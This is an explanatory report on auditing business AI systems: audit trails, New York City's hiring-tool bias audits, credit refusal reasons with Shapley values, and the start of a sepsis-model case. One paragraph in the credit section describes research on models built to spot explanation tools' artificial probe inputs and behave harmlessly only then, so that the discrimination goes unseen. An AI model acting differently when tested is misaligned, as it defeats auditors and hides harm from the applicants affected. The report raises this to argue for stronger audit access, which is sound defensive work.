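# Auditing AI systems in business: transparency, audit trails and the scope of the model

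## What an audit of an AI system requires, and who asks for one

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based examination of what the system did and the controls it operated under. Accountants have audited company books for well over a century, but the practice of auditing software that makes or shapes decisions about people is young and still unsettled. In an early and well-known case from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Without seeing the formula, its reporters compared the program's scores with the defendants' later records. They concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants, which the vendor disputed.

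Businesses now use AI systems in lending, hiring, claims handling, medicine and manufacturing, and a growing number of outsiders want to check them. They can do this only if a system is auditable, which means that someone other than the operator can check, with evidence, what the system did and under which controls. People often say "transparent" or "explainable" when they mean this, but a company can spend a lot on making a system transparent or explainable and still lack the evidence an auditor needs.

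### Transparency, interpretability, explainability, auditability

An AI system is transparent when its makers disclose how they built it, what it is for and how well it performs. A model is interpretable when a person can read its workings directly, as with a table that awards points for income and years in a job. A system is explainable when it is possible to show which factors or steps led to an output. Sometimes that explanation comes from reading the model. When nobody can read the model, a separate method computes an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, treat auditability as a separate property that a system may have "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", though they add that both qualities make an auditor's work easier.

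Suppose a homeowner claims for a ceiling ruined by water, and the insurer's software rejects the claim as slow seepage, which the policy excludes. The insurer may have been transparent about the software, publishing a long description that includes its error rate, but nobody can check this decision without the photographs and readings that went into the software that day. Or the software may be an easily interpreted rule of five lines that refuses any claim where the damp reading passes a threshold and the pipe is over twenty years old. If staff changed the threshold twice that spring without recording the dates, an outsider cannot tell which version of the rule was applied to the claim. The refusal letter may even give the age of the pipe as the reason, but the homeowner has no way to find out whether that explanation is true.

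Suppose instead that the software is a neural network with millions of numbers that no one can interpret, and that the refusal letter gives no reason. The insurer has kept the photographs, the exact version of the network, its output and the name of the employee who signed the refusal. An outside examiner is allowed to run the claim again. Loss adjusters have also visited two hundred randomly chosen homes whose claims were refused, to see how often the software was wrong. The system is neither transparent nor interpretable, but the examiner can still establish most of what matters about it. She cannot explain why the software refused the claim, which is a real gap for a homeowner who wants to contest the decision. Auditability is a matter of degree, and it helps to assess its parts separately.

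### Four questions about an output

Reconstructing an output means establishing from records what went in, which version ran, what came out and who acted on it. This requires an audit trail, a time-ordered record of inputs, versions, outputs, approvals and changes, kept so that tampering can be detected. One common method gives each entry a checksum that depends on the entry before it, so if someone alters an old entry, the later checksums no longer match. In *Statement 4* of its technical standard for government AI, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". It suggests that they log, among other things, the system version and every modification, including who made it, on what authority and why. But it lets agencies choose whether to capture inputs and outputs. There can be good privacy grounds for not capturing them, but an agency that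 doesn't will be unable to reconstruct outputs.

Reproduction means running the same input through the same version of the system and getting the same output. The rerun is the evidence, and to do it the auditor needs a saved copy of the version, its settings, and anything the system looked up at the time, such as an exchange rate. The Australian agency uses "reproducibility" more loosely, to mean that developers who repeat an experiment on the same dataset should get a model that performs about as well. A team can meet that standard and still be unable to reproduce a particular past decision, such as a refusal.

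An explanation identifies which factors or steps led to an output, and the evidence for it depends on the model. If the model is interpretable, the auditor can follow its arithmetic. Otherwise, she relies on a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate calculation about how the model reached its output and can be wrong. She can partly check this explanation by changing only the factor cited and seeing whether the output changes. For example, if an insurer attributes a score to a pipe's age, entering a newer pipe should change the score.

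Evaluation compares outputs with real outcomes or with a standard to see whether they were right. The evidence has to come from outside the system, such as from adjusters' visits, loan repayments or diagnoses that later tests confirmed. It is often the most expensive evidence to gather, and it tends to be skewed, since a lender rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Validation organises this work into an independent check that a model is sound and performs as expected for its intended use.

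A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee good answers to the others. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong result every time it is given the same inputs. A thorough log can record a bad decision in full, and a model with excellent test results may have left no trace of what it did with a particular applicant last March.

An auditor's access to the model also limits what they can check. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to its weights and activations or to its training data. Black-box access is enough to rerun the model or test the effect of changing one factor, provided the operator can prove which version is responding. Tracing the model's calculations requires access to its weights and activations.

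### Models, agents and four senses of scope

A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Given the records of a hundred thousand past loans, the computer changes the weights until the model's predictions come close to what the borrowers did. The model can then score new applications. A small model may have a dozen weights, but the largest have many billions, and no one can follow a calculation of that size by reading through it.

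A language model is trained to calculate how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick often involves a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Developers adapt language models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, usually specialised, set of examples. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, email or code. Typically, a language model generates an instruction for the next step, and ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the model's input.

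When someone calls a system "narrow", they may be referring to any of four properties. Task scope is the range of purposes the system is approved for. Model breadth is the range of things the underlying model can do, whether or not anyone has approved them. Output freedom is the number of forms an output may take, from a single score to open text. Authority is the set of actions the system can take without a person's approval.

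Task scope, output freedom, authority and model breadth can easily differ within one system. An insurer might use a general language model, which could also write verse or computer code, to sort incoming letters into "motor", "home" and "other". The surrounding software rejects any output except those three words, and a clerk still opens every letter. Task scope, output freedom and authority are close to minimal, but the model is very broad. An oddly worded letter might trigger behaviour that tests of the sorting never covered, though the worst result would be a letter in the wrong tray.

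An accounts department might have a rule, with no trained model involved, that pays any invoice under $5,000 if it carries a valid order number. An auditor can read the rule in seconds and test it in an afternoon. But the stakes are higher than with the very large model in the post room, because the rule pays out money without anyone's approval, and a supplier who discovers the limit can send ten invoices for $4,900 each.

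### Who asks, and on what footing

Regulators have the clearest basis for requesting an audit because statutes support their demands. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which Verma and colleagues say include hiring and promotion tools. In Illinois, amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) summarises them as requiring notice of AI in employment decisions and prohibiting its discriminatory use. Notice alone provides only transparency, and regulators need the power to compel evidence to enforce a demand for it. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can issue subpoenas, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to inventory their AI tools and decide which records to preserve before the department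 contacts them.

Public auditors make the same demand of government bodies, which often have little to show them. City & State (2026), covering a review by the state Comptroller, reported that New York City relied on its own agencies to declare which AI tools they use. An auditor who starts from such a list can examine only the tools that agencies chose to declare.

Courts become involved after a dispute has begun. Each side then has to hand over relevant records, and a business that cannot reconstruct its own decision must defend it without evidence. This ought to encourage record-keeping, but the risk of a lawsuit can also make it cheaper for a business not to measure its system's effects. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's hiring-tool law, points out that an employer who measures a disparity and publishes it also supplies evidence to anyone who wants to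 sue.

Corporate customers ask for audits because they are often responsible for decisions made with models they do not own. Most employers, for example, lease their hiring tools. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which an employer "asks the vendor for a bias audit" and the vendor passes historical data to the auditor. If the vendor declines, the employer can rely only on its contract, so it needs to secure access before signing. Insurers also ask for commercial reasons. Before pricing a policy that covers a firm against its own errors, an insurer has reason to find out what the firm's software can do unsupervised. After a loss, the insurer needs records to establish what happened and whether the policy covers it.

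Internal auditors answer to a company's own leadership and test whether staff follow its controls. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give their findings limited credence, partly because companies seldom share the results. Financial-statement auditors come from outside the company and are concerned with the figures in its accounts. If a bank's accounts include a model's estimate of how many loans will go bad, professional standards oblige the auditor to gather sufficient evidence for that figure. The auditor will therefore want to know which version of the model produced it, whether anyone altered the model during the year and who approved the change. The auditor does not need an explanation for each borrower, but a borrower in court may need one for their own loan and care very little about the total. This is one reason a single set of records seldom satisfies everybody.

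### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, but the requirement has had little effect. Under Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

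The required calculation is short. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the number selected in each category of sex and race by the number who applied, which gives the selection rate. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. These rows come from the city's own illustration:

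| Category | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last row uses white men, at 52.2%, as the comparison group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each category that scores above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. It is an odd measure for an employer that interviews only the top tenth, because two groups can score above the median equally often but reach the top tenth at very different rates.

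American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 without breaching it, though other discrimination law would still apply. In a small group, a single selection can also move the ratio across the 0.8 threshold. In the city's example, only the seventeen Native American or Alaska Native women fall below 0.8, and one more selection among them would have raised their ratio to 0.90. These women make up less than 2% of the data, and the city's rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that small, as long as the summary gives the category's numbers and a justification.

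All of this is only part of an evaluation. The ratio measures whether outcomes differ between groups, not whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A rejected applicant could not use it to reconstruct, reproduce or explain her rejection. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

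How many employers complied? In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to thirty minutes each. The team ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices, and only 11 employers had published both. (The sample came from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it leans towards professional jobs.)

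A missing report may mean that the employer has no such tool, that its tool falls outside the law, that the report is hard to find on its website, or that the employer is in breach. Nobody outside the company can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance" and do not read the missing reports as mass evasion. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up, 23 said it did not apply to them. There is still reason to suspect some employers, because auditors in a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The maximum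 penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the published audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The first figure is a share of audits and the second a share of individual ratios, so they conflict less than they seem to. An audit that follows the city's template can contain up to 23 ratios. If low ratios were distributed at random, a rate of nine in 386 would put at least one in about 42% of audits with all 23.

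Missing demographic data is a bigger worry. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far that could shift the results. Suppose a tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and all *x* applicants with no recorded category also belong to that group. The group's true selection rate then lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). The city's illustration includes 250 people with no recorded category. If all of them were Black and white applicants' selection rate stayed fixed, the ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme case, since the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. Under the extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants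 have the same make-up as the known ones.

The rule allows artificial "test data" where there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the audit did not measure the tool. The reports also often lacked basic facts needed to reconstruct an audit. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits or the job in question in 62%. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had moved between 2023 and 2024 because the tool had changed or because the applicants had.

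Enforcement did little to correct this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's commissioner at the time told the city council in June that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", had received no new resources to fill the gap, and had not seen a significant number of complaints. A review that the state Comptroller published six months later helps explain the scarcity of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

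Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the department had checked employers that had already published audits, and even there it missed most of the potential faults. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. One of those it refused was for a process to find violators without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to do that, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had the power and rarely used it. Under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, the department has since become stricter across its work,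 and WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

### The case for narrow systems

Many people who build or buy AI systems hold that narrower ones are easier to audit, and they have good reasons. One is that narrower systems have fewer possible inputs to test. A tool that takes ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs, and an auditor can test them all. A tool that accepts a hundred words of free text, from a vocabulary of ten thousand, has about 10^400. An auditor can test only a sample of these, and has to argue that the sample resembles the inputs the tool will receive in practice.

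A narrow system is also more likely to have a definable right answer. An auditor can check a credit model's prediction against whether the borrower repaid. Two competent readers may disagree about whether a letter drafted by a language model is any good, which leaves the auditor without a fixed standard. New York's formula also needs a narrow system, because an auditor cannot compute a selection rate from a paragraph of text. The city's rule covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and excludes software that merely transcribes or translates.

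A scoring tool also needs simpler records than an agent does. One row may be enough if it lists the inputs, the version, the score and the name of whoever acted on it. To reconstruct what an agent did, an auditor needs each document it opened, each intermediate step, and the state of every database when the agent consulted it.

But these reasons rest on different senses of scope. Limiting the task and its inputs reduces the number of cases, restricting the outputs makes it possible to define a right answer, and limiting the system's steps and authority keeps the records short. The breadth of the model has no direct effect on any of these. It matters only if abilities outside the approved task can affect behaviour within it, which is an empirical question. A company that replaces a large language model with a small one, but still lets it write free text and send emails, may have gained very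 little that an auditor can use.

The New York audits also show that narrow outputs alone don't guarantee a good audit. Scores and rankings are about as narrow as outputs get, and the required calculations are simple division. The audits still went wrong because demographic data and version numbers were missing, and because the rule left each employer to judge whether it had to comply.

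## Credit scoring models that must give reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to explain refusals for far longer than New York employers have had to publish bias audits. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and in 1976 Congress amended it to require reasons when a lender refuses credit. Lenders that use the simplest kind of scoring model can find those reasons with little more than subtraction, but many would now prefer to use models for which they first need a theory of what counts as a reason.

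### What the law requires in late 2026

The Act's detailed rules are in Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses a higher limit. The reasons have to be specific, so a lender cannot just tell people they missed the qualifying score.

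Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must come from the factors the lender actually scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name "age of automobile" if it was one of them, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Passing on the key factors behind an applicant's credit score is not enough, because the lender may have based its decision on something else.

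Congress had more than one purpose in requiring lenders to give applicants notice of the reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) stresses the aim of deterring discrimination, which a lender could hide if it could give an innocuous reason in place of the real one. The notice is also meant to educate applicants so that they can improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. These purposes can favour different explanations of the same refusal.

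The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty to give reasons even to models that the lender itself cannot interpret. A lender could not use a complex algorithm if that left it unable to give accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own model was no defence. A footnote warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a box on the government's sample form was enough only if the box gave a specific and principal reason.

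The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and includes them in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It made no specific objection to either circular and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final."

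The statute and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons, and applicants can still sue. The bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21, but the three major changes that the National Consumer Law Center lists concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes. A lender with a complex model therefore owes applicants the same specific reasons as it did in 2022, although the bureau is now less likely to check them.

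### A scorecard on one sheet

A points scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose a lender scores three things: utilisation, which is the share of their credit limits that applicants are using, any recent missed payment, and the age of their oldest account. The pass mark is 120, and one applicant's sheet looks like this:

| Characteristic | Points earned | Maximum | Points lost |
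|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15 | 60 | 45 |
| Recent missed payment | 10 | 75 | 65 |
| Account age | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 185 | 115 |

The lender refuses the application. The missed payment took the most points off the score, so it is the first reason on the notice, and utilisation is the second.

If the sheet also records the applicant's underlying figures, the date, the version of the card and the name of the employee who signed the refusal, an auditor can reconstruct the decision and recalculate the score by hand. The column of lost points explains the refusal, and it is the calculation itself rather than an account worked out afterwards. To evaluate the card, the auditor takes a year's sheets for approved applicants and checks whether people with higher totals repaid more often. The sheets supply the predictions, but the repayment records have to come from elsewhere.

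The commentary describes two methods of choosing reasons. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use a different method, such as counting points lost from the maximum, only if it gives substantially similar results.

Suppose people who just passed averaged 40 points for utilisation, 52 for missed payments and 30 for account age. The applicant is 25 points short on utilisation and 42 short on missed payments, so missed payments is still the main reason. But if those averages were 50, 38 and 34, the shortfalls would be 35 and 28, and utilisation would come first. In both cases the applicant is above average on account age, so listing it as a third reason because it lost five points would cite a factor that helped. The choice of comparison group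 hardly matters with three factors, but on a scorecard with fifteen it could affect which four reasons the applicant sees.

### Boosted trees and Shapley values

Many lenders would rather use boosted trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of questions, such as whether utilisation is above 70%, and gives each group a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. The effect of one fact can then depend on the others. High utilisation might matter much less for someone who always pays on time than for someone who doesn't.

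A boosted-tree credit model is narrow in every sense. It is approved for one task and can do nothing else, its output is a single number, and it need not have authority to refuse anybody. With the saved model and the applicant's data, an auditor can reproduce a score as reliably as with a scorecard, and can evaluate the scores against repayments in the same way. Only explaining the score is harder, because there is no column of points to read. Both of the commentary's methods depend on each factor having its own score, which is not the case in a boosted-tree model.

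The usual remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In credit, the players are the applicant's characteristics, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant, called the baseline. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the applicant and *r* for the baseline. For any set *S* of characteristics, *v*(*S*) is the change in score when the baseline takes on the applicant's values for that set and keeps its own for the rest. With *n* characteristics, the Shapley value of characteristic *j* is

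φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*. In words: turn the baseline into the applicant one characteristic at a time, note how much the score moves when *j* changes, and average that movement over every possible order. The values always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), so no part of the gap goes unassigned. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends this version, known as Baseline Shapley, for credit refusals, and points out that it works with any kind of model.

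Suppose a boosted-tree model with the same pass mark of 120 gives these scores, with account age held fixed:

| Last missed payment | Score at 10% utilisation | Score at 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 | 150 |
| Two years ago | 125 | 75 |
| Last month | 110 | 70 |

The applicant missed a payment last month, has 90% utilisation and scores 70. The baseline applicant has no missed payments and 10% utilisation, and scores 180. Changing utilisation first lowers the score by 30 points (180 to 150), and changing it second lowers the score by 40 (110 to 70), an average of 35. The missed payment lowers the score by 80 or 70 points depending on the order, an average of 75. The two averages add up to the 110-point gap, and the missed payment is clearly the main reason for it.

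Suppose the applicant is instead compared with someone who only just passed, with 10% utilisation, a missed payment two years ago and a score of 125. Utilisation lowers the score by 50 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second, an average of 45. Having missed a payment last month rather than two years ago lowers it by 5 or 15 points, depending on the order, an average of 10. Utilisation is now the main reason by a wide margin, although the model, the applicant and the formula are unchanged and both sets of numbers add up to the full difference in score.

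The comparison with someone who narrowly passed is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. An investigator looking for discrimination might prefer to compare the applicant with approved applicants of another race. The formula does not determine which comparison to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the values over a weighted set of passing applicants, and warns that an exact total does not show that the lender chose the set and weights well. It also raises a problem with wording the reasons for a refusal. If a lender treats all the revolving-credit fields as one block, a large value for the block does not show whether the applicant had high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. The values of the separate fields also do not generally add up to the value of the block.

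*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known software for these calculations. In its common form, SHAP estimates how much each characteristic contributed to the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output over a background sample. A lender that changes this sample can therefore change the reasons. When there are too many characteristics to work through every set of them, SHAP samples the sets or, for tree models, uses a shortcut based on the trees' structure. The result describes the model's arithmetic and doesn't estimate how much the applicant's risk of default would fall if she paid down her credit cards, or whether the lender would then approve her.

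### Rudin's argument and the lenders' reply

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, Rudin (2019) argues against explaining such models at all. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so the lender could use the explanation instead. Any other explanation is wrong for some applicants, and neither they nor an auditor can tell which ones.

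This objection works best against methods such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one applicant and presents the formula as the explanation. It works less well against exact Shapley values, which do not approximate the model's scores but can divide a correct total among the model's inputs in several defensible ways. A refused applicant may not care much about the distinction, since both methods leave the lender some freedom in choosing which reasons to give.

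Rudin also claims that readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and payment history. She reasons that such data tend to allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that some of these are likely to be simple. One of her examples is COMPAS, the program whose scores ProPublica examined. In the same Florida data, a three-line rule that uses only age, sex and number of past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

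In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build an opaque model on home-equity loan data and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, report that the methods her team tried, from linear models to deep neural networks, differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

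Lenders argue that complex models predict better and that even small gains are worth having. For a lender that makes 200,000 loans a year, a model that cuts the default rate from 5.0% to 4.8% prevents 400 defaults. At a loss of $5,000 each, that saves $2 million a year. Better predictions can also help applicants whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse.

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens, Seow and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight datasets. Several methods, especially those that combine many models, outperformed logistic regression, the standard technique behind scorecards. Lessmann and colleagues suggested that researchers use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, as the benchmark instead of logistic regression.

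These results conflict less than they appear to. The FICO competition supplied about two dozen columns prepared by specialists, which already contained much of what a complex model could have discovered. A lender with thousands of raw fields may well see a larger gap between opaque and readable models. But Rudin's claim depends on a comparison with the best readable model, and beating plain logistic regression does not show that an opaque model would beat that one. A lender that wants to justify an opaque model ought to run this comparison on its own data, and an auditor can reasonably ask to see the results.

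### How well the explanation tools work

The lenders' reply also holds only if post-hoc explanations are good enough to use in a notice. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, tested this with researchers at Stanford University in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022). They applied tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source methods, to lending models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. In one check, they altered the characteristics that a tool had identified as reasons and measured how far the model's prediction moved. If the tool had found real reasons, the prediction should move further than when they altered characteristics picked at random.

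Some tools passed for complex models as well as simple ones, which suggests that post-hoc explanations can be useful. But quality varied between tools, and none was best at every task. A lender therefore cannot assume that a product sold for writing refusal notices works, and a bank's own model validators would need to repeat this kind of test on the model in use.

Two explanation methods can also both do well on average and still disagree about a particular applicant. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists whether they had seen explanation methods conflict, and 21 said they often had. They then compared six methods on four datasets, including one of German loan applicants. They measured, among other things, how many of the top few characteristics two methods shared and whether both ranked them in the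 same order. The methods often conflicted, and many practitioners had no principled way to choose between them, so they used a favourite.

A refusal notice gives only the top-ranked reasons, so if one method puts utilisation among the four main reasons and another leaves it out, the lender has to choose between them. Regulation B does not specify which method to use. (A language model could write out the reasons in fluent English, but that text would also need checking.) It is sensible for the lender to settle on a method and baseline before it scores anyone, and to record both. That does not make the choice correct, but it stops the lender from switching methods after a complaint to get a more convenient reason.

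A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that hides its discrimination from LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model with artificial applicants, made by mixing values that seldom occur together. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. The explanations then often reflected the harmless rule, though SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. An auditor who receives only the lender's explanations would miss this, which is a good reason to insist on access to the model and to real applications.

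### Additive models

Additive models are a middle course. Like a scorecard, they give each characteristic its own contribution and add the contributions up, but each contribution can follow any curve that the data support. The score is

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a constant and each *f*ⱼ is a curve that an auditor can plot. The curve for utilisation might be flat up to 30%, fall gently to 80% and then drop sharply.

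An explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, learns these curves with boosted trees. Each small tree can use only one characteristic, and training takes the characteristics in turn, making a tiny correction each time. The software then adds together all the trees for each characteristic to produce its curve. It can also add a limited number of terms for pairs of characteristics, such as utilisation and missed payments, and an auditor can read each of these terms as a grid.

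Without pair terms, most of the difficulty with Shapley values disappears. Changing one characteristic moves the score by the same amount whatever the others are, so the order of the changes doesn't matter and the Shapley value is *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ), the same subtraction used with a scorecard. The lender still has to choose a baseline, as with a scorecard. If the model has pair terms, each one again raises the question of how to divide a joint effect between two characteristics.

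In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins, Koch and colleagues (2019) found explainable boosting machines roughly as accurate as random forests and ordinary boosted trees on five datasets, one of which concerned credit card fraud. This supports Rudin's position better than any comparison with logistic regression could, although five datasets are too few to settle the matter for a large lender. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan, Lengerich and colleagues (2021) trained different kinds of additive model on the same data and found that models of similar accuracy could have noticeably different curves. An additive model therefore shows exactly how it computes a score, but another, similarly accurate model might have given the applicant different reasons.

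### Stand-ins for race and wrong data

A scorecard that awards points by postcode would be easy for anyone to read, and a refusal notice citing the postcode would be accurate, but in a segregated city the postcode may largely be a proxy for race. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning from November that rent and employment records can also act as proxies in underwriting.

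An auditor reading the scorecard may suspect that a variable stands in for a protected trait such as race, but needs approval and repayment rates for each group to confirm it. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race. Auditors therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gaps in demographic data can distort the results, much as they did in New York's hiring audits.

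Federal pressure to look for such effects has also weakened. Regulation B recognised disparate-impact liability until July 2026, when the April rule ended it. Under that standard, a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking practice that harmed one group and had no legitimate business justification. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A scorecard that assigns points by postcode is unlikely to provide such evidence. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Their suit is the second such case, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid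 To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Readability doesn't solve the simpler problem of wrong data either. If the missed payment on the sheet belongs to someone else with the same name, the points on the card still add up correctly and the notice still names the factor that the lender scored. Only the applicant is likely to spot the mistake. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to identify the credit bureau or similar company that supplied the information. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the applicant then has 60 days to obtain details of the negative information. The applicant's rights may differ if the lender got a rental history some other way. Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks there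 will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct it.

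## A hospital sepsis alert that its users could not inspect

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Hospitals want to catch it early because each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help them do this. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

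The model has one task, produces one number and cannot treat anybody. The first version was not even complicated. It was a penalised logistic regression, a close relative of the readable credit scorecard:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ))

Each *x* is a fact from the patient's record, each β is a fixed weight, and "penalised" means that training favours small weights. Anyone with the weights could have worked out why a patient scored high. But the model was proprietary, so researchers outside Epic had to treat it as a black box. The obstacle was commercial, so a smaller model or a narrower task would not have removed it.

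### The 2021 validation

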